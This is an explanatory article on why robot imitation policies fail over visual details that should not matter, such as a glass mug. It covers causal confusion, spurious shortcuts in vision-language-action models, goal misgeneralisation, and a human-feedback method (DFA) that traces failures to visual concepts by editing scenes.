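# Task-irrelevant visual concepts as causes of policy failure, and how human feedback identifies them

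## What does it mean for a policy to fail over something that should not matter?

A policy is the learned function that turns a robot's observations, here camera images, into actions. One common way to train a policy is imitation learning, in which a person demonstrates the task and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the person's actions. Such a policy tends to work in scenes that resemble the demonstrations, but it may fail when some detail of the scene changes, even one that a person would barely notice. Repairing the failure requires finding out which detail caused it and deciding whether that detail should affect the task at all.

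*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a household robot. The factory trained the robot on ceramic and metal mugs. When its buyer tells it at home to "get my mug", it crashes because the mug is glass. Material is a visual concept, a nameable property of an object in the scene, like colour, shape or presence. Glass, ceramic and metal are instantiations of this concept, the values it can take. The change from the factory's mugs to the buyer's is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets in use.

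The policy contains no list of concepts. It maps pixels to movements, and its training does not specify what it should do with pixels unlike any it has seen. The owner also can't tell the cause of a crash from the crash alone. If the robot hits the coffee table, the owner may well blame the table, or the spot where the mug stood, before considering glass as the cause.

### A changed scene and a changed wish

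The glass mug is a shift in the scene. Such a shift can come from a new instantiation or from a distractor, which is an extra object that was not part of the task in training, such as a cat that walks in.

A policy can also fail because of a shift in the reward, the formal statement of what the agent should achieve. The reward the current user wants may differ from the one the policy learned to pursue. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the instruction is "get the fruit". The factory trained the robot to get apples, but the user means any fruit. If there is an orange on the table, the robot leaves it there, as it was trained to, and the user sees a failure. The user need not have changed their mind, since a short instruction leaves a good deal unsaid. Peng and colleagues assume that neither the model nor the user knows of the mismatch beforehand.

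Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) build the same division into *LIBERO-PRO*, a benchmark for robot policies. They define a task as a triple (*l*, *e*, *G*), where *l* is the instruction, *e* the environment and *G* a test of whether the final state counts as success. Recolouring or resizing an object changes *e* but not *G*, whereas changing the target or action changes *G*. They call colour, texture and size "non-essential" attributes, a design choice that is reasonable for their tasks but would be wrong for a user who wants the red bowl.

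### Relevance belongs to the user's goal

A concept is task-relevant if changing it should change the agent's actions, given the desired reward, and task-irrelevant otherwise. Formally, let *s* and *s̃* be two scenes that differ in only one concept, and let *a*\*(*s*, *R*′) be the actions that a user with desired reward *R*′ would want in scene *s*. The concept is task-irrelevant for that change when *a*\*(*s*, *R*′) = *a*\*(*s̃*, *R*′), regardless of what the policy does.

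Suppose two people own identical robots. The first wants the robot to handle all mugs alike. The glass mug is about the same size and shape as the ceramic ones, so the same movements will fetch it, and material is irrelevant. The second owner regards the glass object as a cup, so the robot should leave it where it is when asked for a mug, and material is relevant. The object, the camera image and the policy are identical in both homes, so inspecting them cannot reveal which owner the robot is working for.

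Relevance depends on what the task physically requires as well as on what a person prefers. In the navigation tasks that Peng and colleagues use, a distractor counts as irrelevant when it stands to one side and as relevant when it blocks the way, because the agent then has to go around it even if nobody cares about the obstacle itself. Similarly, if glass needed a gentler grip than ceramic, material would be relevant for the first owner too, whether or not that owner had ever thought about it.

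### Cause belongs to the policy

We can use the same pair of scenes to test the policy. Let π(*s*) be what the policy does in scene *s*. Its actions depend on the concept if π(*s*) ≠ π(*s̃*), and the concept caused the failure if the edit turns the wrong actions into the ones the user wanted. For example, we can replace the glass mug with a ceramic one, leave the rest of the room unchanged, and check whether the robot now makes the right movements. DFA, the method Peng and colleagues propose, searches through edits of this kind. A spurious cue is a task-irrelevant concept that the policy's actions depend on.

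The mug example is invented, but the failure is easy to produce. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on a pretrained vision-language model and given instructions in words. The team took tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, and changed one aspect of them at a time. New textures on the table and background cut WorldVLA's success rate from 79.1 to 14.5 percent, but OpenVLA-OFT's only from 97.1 to 92.4 percent. Both models were tested on the same tasks, so the difference must lie in the policies.

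Equal scores on the unaltered tasks do not rule out such differences. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a later stress test of seven policies, includes two that both succeed 95 percent of the time in clean conditions but differ by 7.71 percentage points under perturbation. Misleading instructions nearly eliminated the success of two models, while motion blur was especially harmful to another.

Newer policies still have this problem. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a recent model, ABot-M0, has a success rate of 96.75 percent on standard LIBERO and 80.03 percent on the 10,030 altered versions from *LIBERO-Plus*, with no extra training. This drop of about 17 points is much smaller than that of many 2025 models, but it reflects more than spurious visual cues because the alterations also include different camera angles and reworded instructions.

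Cause and relevance can therefore combine in four ways, and each calls for a different repair.

| | The concept does not matter to the user | The concept matters to the user |
|---|---|---|
| **The concept caused the failure** | The robot crashes over a glass mug, and the user wants mugs of any material. Repair: data augmentation, which adds copies of a demonstration with the material altered and the actions kept. | The robot crashes over a glass mug, and the user wants the glass one and no other. Repair: demonstrations with the glass mug, in which material still decides what to fetch. |
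| **The concept did not cause the failure** | The colour of the coffee table, in the same crash. Repair: none for this concept; look for the cause elsewhere. | The user wants the yellow object, and the robot fetches the red one because its actions do not depend on colour. Repair: varied training scenes in which colour decides the right action. |

In both cases in the top row, the robot crashes with a glass mug but would have succeeded with a ceramic one. An engineer with full access to the policy could establish this, but choosing the right repair also requires knowing what the user wants.

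In the case at the bottom right, the robot brought an object of the wrong colour because colour did not guide its actions, as it should have. Suppose someone swaps the colours of the two objects. The robot makes the same movements as before and this time happens to come back with a yellow object. The outcome has improved but the actions have not changed, so colour was not guiding them.

Some policies fail by ignoring changes that would matter to any user. Fei and colleagues asked models to pick up the tomato sauce in scenes where the models had learned to pick up the alphabet soup. Both items were present, but success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original action. Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the policy they tested still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

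A policy that ignores its instructions can easily look robust. When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, the average loss was 25.3 points, the second smallest among the seven kinds of alteration they tested, which suggested a good grasp of language. But when they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. A high score under irrelevant changes is a good sign only if the policy also responds to relevant ones, so a benchmark has to test for both.

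### Not knowing the goal and not knowing how to reach it

*Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift* (Peng, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper from shortly before DFA, divides failures differently. It considers policies that can pursue several goals. Such a policy may fail because it cannot infer which goal the user has in mind (a "what" failure) or because it does not know which actions achieve that goal (a "how" failure). If the user wants the mug, a robot that goes for the bowl has a "what" failure, and one that goes for the mug but knocks it over has a "how" failure.

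A policy's actions often don't reveal why it failed. If a gripper closes on nothing a few centimetres from the mug, it may have aimed at the wrong thing or aimed badly at the right one. In the workshop paper's experiments, people saw a masked version of the camera image that used the policy's attention to indicate what it treated as relevant to the task. Participants identified the type of failure significantly better with the mask than from actions alone, and Peng and colleagues report that fine-tuning (further training of the existing policy) went better when it used their answers. Such a mask can show that the policy is attending to the mug, but it can't distinguish between the mug's material, colour and shape, because they all occupy the same patch of the image.

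Glass might keep the policy from identifying the mug as the target, or the policy might find the mug but misjudge the reach because glass is transparent. In both cases, the mug's material causes the failure, and the first owner would call that material irrelevant. Peng's (2023) master's thesis, *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment*, separates errors in inferring the user's true reward from errors in taking the correct actions, and develops DFA to help users diagnose the source.

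Other work on learned agents draws related distinctions between kinds of failure. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) compared where game-playing agents and people look on the screen. It labels one Breakout failure "bad perception" because the agent was not attending to the ball, and one Ms. Pac-Man failure "bad policy" because the agent attended to the right things but chose the wrong move. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, classifies each failed run by its first unrecoverable error, using 21 codes. "Mind" errors concern perception and reasoning about the task, while "Act" errors occur when the system selects an appropriate action but executes it incorrectly. These categories identify what went wrong inside the agent, but not which feature of the scene triggered the failure.

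### When the skill survives and the aim is wrong

A policy can also fail while acting competently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, without demonstrations. In one environment, the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

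They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its capabilities in the new situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. CoinRun also differs from the apple case, where the factory rewarded something other than what the user wanted. CoinRun always rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but the agent learned to move right.

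In the table's terms, the coin's position matters, but the policy's actions hardly depend on it. Varying the coin's position during training, which is the repair suited to that cell, worked. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level coped with coins anywhere in it.

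A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the mug example. They trained an agent with a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Choosing by colour over shape is a failure if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines, but not if they wanted it to reach yellow things. The training reward fits both goals equally well, because the rewarded object was always both yellow and a line. Demonstrations can leave the same ambiguity, and a learner that resolves it by relying on features that accompany the demonstrator's actions without causing them shows what researchers call causal confusion.

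## Why do demonstrations not show which visual features matter?

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces causal confusion with an example from driving. Two networks of the same design learn to drive by imitating the same recordings. One receives images that show the dashboard and the view through the windscreen, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both imitate the driver accurately on the recordings, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and the network that receives the full images has learned to brake when the light is on.

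In the recordings this rule almost never fails, because the light and the braking occur together. Once the network is driving, the light can come on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so a pedestrian in the road does not make it brake. The glass mug was an outside change to the scene, but here the policy itself causes the distribution shift by replacing the driver, whose braking had kept the light informative.

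Driving researchers had already seen policies get worse when given more information, but had not traced the problem to causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Policies that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than policies that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but they drove about half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38.

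To produce the effect in controlled experiments, de Haan and colleagues used five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a small car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill; a simulated one-legged hopper; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They gave some policies the expert's previous action as input, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Experts often repeat their last action, so it predicts the next one well without causing it.

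All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies whose input left out the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those given it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had lower held-out error but scored worse in play. A developer who chose between the two Pong policies by held-out error, the usual check, would therefore have picked the worse one.

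### Statistics on the recordings do not settle it

Even a closer analysis of the recordings may not identify the causes. De Haan and colleagues measured mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable reveals about another, on MountainCar. Knowing each of the two variables that drive the expert's action revealed 0.377 and 0.707 bits about it, and knowing the irrelevant previous action revealed 0.654. Ranking the variables by association would therefore put the previous action above one of the true causes.

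Standard causal discovery methods go further and measure how much each variable adds to predicting the expert's action once the past is known. Given the previous state and action, each of the three variables carried less than 0.03 bits of information about the expert's action, and the irrelevant one carried the most. Taken at face value, this means that nothing in the scene causes the action. The method fails because the previous state and action determine the present state through the physics of the task, so the present state adds almost nothing.

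The recordings don't include interventions. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the textbook example of a farmer who wants to know how a lawn sprinkler affects a slippery pavement. If the farmer looks only at days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes, the sprinkler's effect is mixed with that of the season, which affects both the sprinkler and the rain. Setting the sprinkler to ten minutes in every season removes the season's effect on the sprinkler. The equivalent for the car is to switch the brake light on and off by hand and watch the driver, who will ignore it.

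As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that contains a policy for every candidate causal graph. If the scene consists of *n* separate variables, each of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> candidate graphs. Each graph can be written as a mask *G*, a list of *n* zeros and ones that hides some variables and leaves the others visible. During training, each example gets a new random mask, and the network is trained to predict the expert's action from the visible variables.

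Choosing among these policies requires new information, which the learner can get in two ways. It can run policies with different masks, record the total reward of each run, and use a regression to find which visible variables are associated with high reward. Or it can collect the situations in which the masked policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and keep the mask whose policy best matches the answers.

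Running policies and querying the expert both identified the true causes in MountainCar and the hopper. Running policies took tens of episodes. Querying the expert took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly queries the expert about situations the learner reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries for similar results on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the hopper. Expert queries did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with an expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. Running policies worked in these games, and on Pong and UpNDown it eliminated the performance gap caused by the extra number.

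The assumption of separate variables is hard to meet for a robot with a camera, because pixels are not separate causes. A mug's colour, shape and material share the same pixels, and the robot does not receive them as separate variables. For the games, de Haan and colleagues therefore first trained another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers that ideally vary independently. When they scrambled MountainCar's three variables into mixtures, the reward after intervention fell from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They acknowledge that they tested their remedy only in simplified settings.

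Using the reward signal to pick out the right mask also requires someone to have already written down what counts as success. In the mug example, the robot does not know what its owner counts as success.

### The bowl beside the cup

A brake light comes on because the driver brakes, whereas the material of a mug, or the object next to it, merely accompanies the right action and is not caused by anything the demonstrator does. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who teaches a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup that always has a bowl beside it. The robot may learn to go to the cup or to the place beside the bowl.

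They show with linear regression why the demonstrations cannot decide between the two. Let each row of a matrix *M* hold what the robot observes at one moment, let *U* hold the demonstrated actions, and let *W*\* be the weights that the person actually uses, so that *U* = *MW*\*. Now suppose there is some non-zero *V* with *MV* = 0. Such a *V* belongs to the null space of *M*. Then

*M*(*W*\* + *V*) = *MW*\* + *MV* = *U*,

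so the weights *W*\* + *V* reproduce every demonstration exactly as well as the true ones. They also do no harm in use, as long as new scenes *M*<sub>test</sub> keep the same pattern and *M*<sub>test</sub>*V* is still zero. When the pattern breaks, the robot's actions are off by *M*<sub>test</sub>*V*.

A null space of this kind appears only when some inputs are exact linear combinations of others. Dai and colleagues incorrectly write that it appears whenever there is "non-zero correlation" between the inputs. If the positions of the cup and the bowl have a correlation of 0.99, *M* still has no null space, and error-free demonstrations would still give *W*\* exactly.

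When two inputs are correlated but not exactly dependent, the estimates of their weights are unstable. If the inputs have equal spread and correlation *ρ*, small errors by the demonstrator cause 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times as much variance in each weight as they would if the inputs were uncorrelated, or about 50 times as much at *ρ* = 0.99. More demonstrations of the same kind slowly remove this instability, but they do not resolve exact dependence.

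Pixel values in raw camera images are usually exactly linearly dependent across a set of demonstrations. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, so a linear policy trained on fewer than 30,000 frames has a null space, meaning that some changes to its weights don't affect its output on any of those frames. Deep networks are not linear regressions, but they have the same basic problem, since many different networks fit the same demonstrations.

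The numbers are easy to follow in a small case. Let *c* be the position of the cup along the counter and *b* the position of the bowl, in centimetres and each measured from its own zero, so that a bowl that always stands the same distance from the cup gives *b* = *c*. The person always reaches for the cup, so the action is *u* = *c*. The robot looks for weights in

*u* = *w<sub>c</sub>c* + *w<sub>b</sub>b*.

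Because *b* = *c* in every demonstration, this reduces to *u* = (*w<sub>c</sub>* + *w<sub>b</sub>*)*c*, and any two weights that sum to one fit perfectly.

| Rule the robot may have learned | Weights (*w<sub>c</sub>*, *w<sub>b</sub>*) | Training scene: *c* = 20, *b* = 20 | New scene: *c* = 30, *b* = 70 | Separating scene: *c* = 10, *b* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cup | (1, 0) | 20 | 30 | 10 |
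| Go halfway between | (0.5, 0.5) | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Go beside the bowl | (0, 1) | 20 | 70 | 40 |

In the new scene, the robot may go anywhere from 30 to 70, or outside that range if one of the weights is negative. The usual formula for underdetermined regression, which Dai and colleagues also use, picks the smallest weights that fit the demonstrations. Those are the weights in the middle row, so the gripper closes at 50, which is neither the cup's position nor the place beside the bowl.

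A thousand more demonstrations with *b* = *c* would not change the table. Every row but the top one is ruled out by a demonstration with the objects moved apart, at *c* = 10 and *b* = 40, in which the person reaches to *u* = 10. It gives 10*w<sub>c</sub>* + 40*w<sub>b</sub>* = 10, which together with *w<sub>c</sub>* + *w<sub>b</sub>* = 1 implies *w<sub>b</sub>* = 0. Telling the robot that the bowl does not matter sets *w<sub>b</sub>* to zero directly, without any demonstration. Dai and colleagues collect such statements by having people mark and name the relevant objects while they demonstrate.

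The distance between the objects also matters, because when they are close together the equations are nearly dependent and a small error can change the weights a lot. If the person moves the bowl by only one centimetre, to *c* = 10 and *b* = 11, and their hand slips by one centimetre, to *u* = 11, the equations give *w<sub>b</sub>* = 1 and the robot follows only the bowl. With the bowl at 40, the same slip gives *w<sub>b</sub>* of about 0.03, and in the new scene the robot lands at about 31, close to the cup.

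The behavior in the bottom row, reaching for the spot beside the bowl, is not always a mistake. Someone might want the robot to do this, perhaps because the saucers are there. As long as the cup and the bowl move together, that person would give the same demonstrations as someone who wants the robot to reach for the cup.

### A concept that never varied

The cup and the bowl moved together. The factory robot's problem with glass is simpler because its demonstrations included no glass mugs. Let *m* be 1 if the mug is glass and 0 otherwise, and let the policy be *u* = *w<sub>c</sub>c* + *w<sub>m</sub>m*. In every demonstration *m* is 0, so the second term is 0 for any value of *w<sub>m</sub>*.

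Gradient descent adjusts a weight in proportion to its input, so if the input is always zero, *w<sub>m</sub>* keeps its random starting value. If that value is −8, the gripper closes eight centimetres short of the first glass mug it reaches for. In a deep network, glass has no input of its own. Its pixels pass through weights that training shaped for other purposes, so the response to glass is a by-product and no more reliable than a random weight.

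This case involves no misleading correlation, so searching the training data for one would find nothing. De Haan and colleagues note a related difficulty for causal discovery. Elements of an image that never change, like the frame of the car around the windscreen, are always predictable from the past, so a statistical test will indicate that they cause nothing. The test would give the same result for a constant feature that the demonstrator cares about a great deal.

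Learning from preferences, an alternative to learning from demonstrations, leaves the same ambiguity about which features matter. A person compares two runs of the robot, and training fits a reward function that gives the preferred run the higher score. If the reward is a sum of features *φ* weighted by *w*, each comparison constrains only *w* · (*φ*₁ − *φ*₂), where *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ are the features of the two runs. Adding to *w* any vector *V* for which *V* · (*φ*₁ − *φ*₂) is zero in every comparison changes none of the predicted preferences.

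In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied rewards that predicted held-out preferences with very little error but still led to poor behaviour. A policy that optimises such a reward tends to move into situations that people's comparisons did not cover, where the reward is wrong.

### Instructions in words do not remove the problem

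A VLA receives an instruction along with the image, which seems to supply the missing information. But the instruction can stand in the same relation to the scene as the cup does to the bowl. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out that people usually collect robot data by repeating one task in one setting, so that a cabinet in the picture nearly always comes with the words "open the cabinet". In symbols, with *ℓ* for the instruction, *v* for the image and *a* for the action,

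*I*(*ℓ*; *a* | *v*) ≤ *H*(*ℓ* | *v*).

The information that the instruction and the action share beyond what the image already contains cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If the instruction can be predicted from the image, that uncertainty is near zero, and the data contain almost nothing from which a policy could learn to use the instruction.

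To see how much this matters, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA without instructions and tested it on the four suites of LIBERO. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the same suites to test VLAs that had been trained with instructions, removing the instructions only at test time.

| Policy | Instructions | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
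| Lian and colleagues' baseline | in training and test | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| | never | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fang and colleagues) | in training and test | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| | in training only | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> (Fang and colleagues) | in training and test | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| | in training only | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
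| π<sub>0</sub> (Fang and colleagues) | in training and test | 96.8 | 98.8 | 85.2 | 95.8 |
| | in training only | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

*Success rates in percent.*

Lian and colleagues report scores of up to 99.6 percent without language, which mainly reflect how the benchmark is built. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene has only one task, so a policy can identify the task without an instruction. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, and the score is 9.8 percent, about what a policy would get by picking a task at random. Because the model never received instructions, its scores do not show whether a normally trained VLA ignores them.

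Fang and colleagues' test addresses that question more directly, and the results differ considerably between models. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still averages 69.1 percent, π<sub>0.5</sub> 51.7 percent and π<sub>0</sub> only 18.5 percent. Some of π<sub>0</sub>'s drop may occur because a blank instruction is an unfamiliar input, rather than because the model relies on instructions.

Outside LIBERO, Lian and colleagues found that training without language lowered the success rate on 24 kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark by only about three points, from 47.8 percent to 44.6. On two large collections of real robot data, the training error was 0.13 without language and 0.08 with it. They call these comparable, although the first is more than 50 percent higher. The model trained without language then had almost no success in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the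 training data. They take this as their key evidence for a visual shortcut, but the model faced an unfamiliar appearance and also was not told the task, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

A better test is to give the policy a different instruction in a familiar scene, as Fei and colleagues did with the tomato sauce. Fang and colleagues built 50 such tasks on the LIBERO layouts, all feasible but rare or absent in the fine-tuning data for that scene. OpenVLA-OFT's gripper touched the object named in the instruction in 4.7 percent of runs. The policy completed the new task in 0.4 percent of runs and the old task instead in 78.6 percent. π<sub>0.5</sub>, the best of the three policies, touched the named object in 30.8 percent of runs, completed the new task in 13.2 percent and completed the old one in 60.9 percent.

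The robot often performed the old task competently when instructed to do a new one, which shows that the scene determined its behavior. Low success on the new tasks would not show this by itself, because the robot could have lacked the skill, especially in the suite with objects it had not seen in fine-tuning. When Fang and colleagues removed the object required for the old task in one suite and kept the new instructions, average success rose from 20 to 40 percent.

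They then tried something close to the cup-and-bowl remedy on a real robot. The robot learned one task per scene from 20 demonstrations, and received zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. Across four alternative tasks with ten trials each, π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternative, 8 with one and 22 with two. A couple of demonstrations that break the pattern help considerably, but they do not fully solve the problem as they do in a linear example without errors. Part of the gain may also come from practice at the new movement.

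### The same data, different shortcuts

If several rules fit the demonstrations equally well, something other than the demonstrations must determine which one a policy learns. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of this in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They trained policies on two tasks, each paired with its own visual cue, such as a camera position. At test time they crossed the pairs, giving the instruction for one task with the cue for the other. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed runs in which the policy attempts the cue's task.

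π<sub>0</sub>, π<sub>0.5</sub> and the much smaller SmolVLA trained on the same demonstrations. With a large difference in camera position, their shortcut rates were 99, 100 and 0 percent respectively. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with an earlier version raised its rate to 45 percent, with wide variation between training runs. Stronger vision-language models did not reliably lower the rate, and the one with the best general benchmark scores produced a policy with a high shortcut rate.

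A policy can have a shortcut rate of zero and still perform poorly. SmolVLA never followed the cue, but it completed the instructed task in only 10 percent of the crossed runs.

Gerigk and colleagues also propose a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, an extra classifier learns to predict the task from the visual features alone, while the visual part of the network is trained to make that prediction fail. This makes the image a less reliable indicator of the task, so the instruction becomes easier to use. With scrubbing, SmolVLA's success in crossed runs rose to 73 percent, and π<sub>0</sub>'s rose from zero to 48 percent while its shortcut rate fell to zero. The method was also tested on a real two-armed robot, where the colour of a cup and a towel in the background had both matched the task during training. Scrubbing changed one variant of SmolVLA from following the cue in every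 crossed run to following the instruction in every one.

These results have limitations. One of three training runs of π<sub>0.5</sub> kept a shortcut rate of about 90 percent, and its success on ordinary, uncrossed runs fell from 66 to 45 percent. The experiments covered only two tasks. Gerigk and colleagues also tuned the strength of the treatment using success in crossed runs, which a developer who does not yet know the spurious cue could not do. Finally, the treatment assumes that the instruction, not the background, should determine what the policy does. The experimenters supplied this assumption about relevance, although it is a safe one in their experiments.

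The same holds for Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead (DILL), the method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). DILL trains an encoder on pairs of clips that show the same behaviour but differ in viewpoint, background, camera or image quality, so the encoder learns to represent what the clips have in common. The policy then learns to predict that representation a few moments ahead and to act on the prediction.

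Among models that use only a fixed outside camera, DILL averages 69.1 percent success on the visual alterations of *LIBERO-Plus*, and the next best, OpenVLA-OFT, averages 57.7 percent. These alterations are changes of camera, lighting, background and image noise. OpenVLA-OFT does better than DILL on changed backgrounds (93.6 against 70.0 percent), changed lighting (76.8 against 69.4) and unaltered scenes (95.3 against 81.6). DILL's higher average comes from camera changes, where OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 10.4 percent of the time, and from noise.

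Not every failure under these alterations comes from a spurious cue. Kim and colleagues provided better evidence on shortcuts by swapping the viewpoints that had accompanied two groups of tasks in training. Their baseline never completed the instructed task, and in 73 percent of runs it attempted the task previously paired with the viewpoint. DILL completed the instructed task in 58 percent of runs and attempted the other in 5 percent. In a similar test on a real robot, success rose from 29.7 to 80.2 percent with DILL. A simpler version of DILL that did not predict the future did about as well there (83.3 percent), so the choice of what to disregard seems to have mattered more than the prediction.

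Kim and colleagues made that choice when they selected the alterations used to make the pairs of clips. They acknowledge that a background pattern can be a spurious cue in one setting and part of the task in another.

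## How is a failure traced to a visual concept?

In the experiments that crossed cues and instructions, the researchers knew which cue to test because they had planted it. When a robot crashes in use, however, its user has to find the cause. DFA's diagnosis step edits the failed scene, runs the policy in each edited copy, and picks the smallest edit that makes the policy act as the user wanted.

In Peng and colleagues' method, the user first watches the policy run in the new scene and judges whether it failed, because only the user knows the desired reward. If it failed, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene. This demonstration provides the correct action for every step, which the search needs as a reference, though a single demonstration reveals little about which concepts matter. In their experiments, an ideal demonstrator provided the demonstration instead of the user.

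The search also needs a concept map Φ and a scene editor. The concept map turns an image into a list with one entry for each concept of each object, such as the colour of the goal. Each entry holds the concept's value, or zero if the object is absent. The editor changes entries in this list, and a generative model draws the matching scene, taking any details not in the list from the original image.

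Let *s* be the failed scene, *s̃* an edited copy, *a<sub>t</sub><sup>h</sup>* the user's action at step *t*, and *ã<sub>t</sub>* the policy's action at step *t* of its run in the edited copy. The search solves

minimise Σ<sub>*i,j*</sub> **1**[Φ(*s*)<sub>*i,j*</sub> ≠ Φ(*s̃*)<sub>*i,j*</sub>]  subject to  |*ã<sub>t</sub>* − *a<sub>t</sub><sup>h</sup>*| < *ε* for every *t*.

The sum counts the entries that differ between the two scenes, where *i* runs over objects and *j* over concepts. The condition requires the policy's actions to stay within a tolerance *ε* of the user's at every step. The search treats the policy as a black box, so it works without information about which materials or colours the factory used in training.

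### The mug scene, edit by edit

Suppose the glass mug stands on a shelf beyond a brown coffee table. The robot has to move 40 centimetres to the left to get past the table and line up with the mug. The list contains the mug's material, the mug's colour and the table's colour. The tolerance is 3 centimetres. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Scene | Edits | Leftward moves (cm) | Largest gap from the user's moves |
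|---|---|---|---|
| User's demonstration | – | 20, 20, 0 | – |
| Policy, scene unchanged | 0 | 20, 5, 0 | 15 |
| Policy, white table | 1 | 20, 6, 0 | 14 |
| Policy, no table | 1 | 20, 5, 0 | 15 |
| Policy, blue glass mug | 1 | 20, 8, 0 | 12 |
| Policy, ceramic mug | 1 | 20, 19, 1 | 1 |
| Policy, ceramic mug and white table | 2 | 20, 20, 1 | 1 |

Removing the table would have prevented the crash, but the robot would have stopped 15 centimetres to one side of the mug. The search rejects that edit because it compares only actions and doesn't check for crashes. Both scenes with a ceramic mug satisfy the condition, and the search returns the one that needs only one edit. The user then sees the failed run beside the successful one. In Peng and colleagues' study, this comparison made people better at naming the cause.

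### The cost of trying everything

Peng and colleagues search exhaustively. This is quick in their simplest domain, a small navigation task with two objects and four colours. VIMA, a simulated robot arm that moves objects on a tabletop, has four objects, 29 shapes and 81 colours. Each object can change to 28 other shapes or 80 other colours, which makes 108 single edits per object and 432 in total.

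Two simultaneous edits change two of the eight entries. There are 6 pairs of shape entries, 6 pairs of colour entries and 16 mixed pairs, so the number of double edits is

6 × 28² + 6 × 80² + 16 × 28 × 80 = 78,944.

Three edits allow 7,941,888 combinations. If each run of the policy took one second, testing all the single edits would take about seven minutes, the double edits 22 hours and the triple edits three months. These counts exclude edits that remove an object. Read literally, the formula counts removing an object in VIMA as two edits, one for its shape and one for its colour.

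Peng and colleagues shorten the search by first checking whether an object's presence affects the policy's behaviour. If it doesn't, the search can skip that object's 108 edits. This helps with objects irrelevant to the task, but hardly with the object the robot has to pick up, because removing that object will nearly always change what the robot does. They also suggest learning from earlier tasks which concepts tend to cause failures, or replacing the enumeration with gradient descent. Gradient descent would generally require access to the policy's internals, which DFA otherwise doesn't need.

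The simulator also helped their search by labeling which object each entry belonged to, but a photograph of a cluttered kitchen has no such labels.

### What a successful edit establishes

If the ceramic mug passes the test, this policy would have made the user's movements in a scene like the failed one but with a ceramic mug. That is a causal claim about one policy and one scene. It does not show that the factory's data lacked glass, or that the same policy would fail with a glass mug in the kitchen, where the light is different. The claim also may not hold for another policy trained on the same demonstrations, since policies can learn different shortcuts from the same data.

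The claim also depends on the list of concepts and on the editor. The ceramic mug led to the answer "material", but it would have led to "transparency" if the list had contained that instead. The two answers suggest different repairs, because an opaque glass mug differs from a ceramic one in material but not in transparency.

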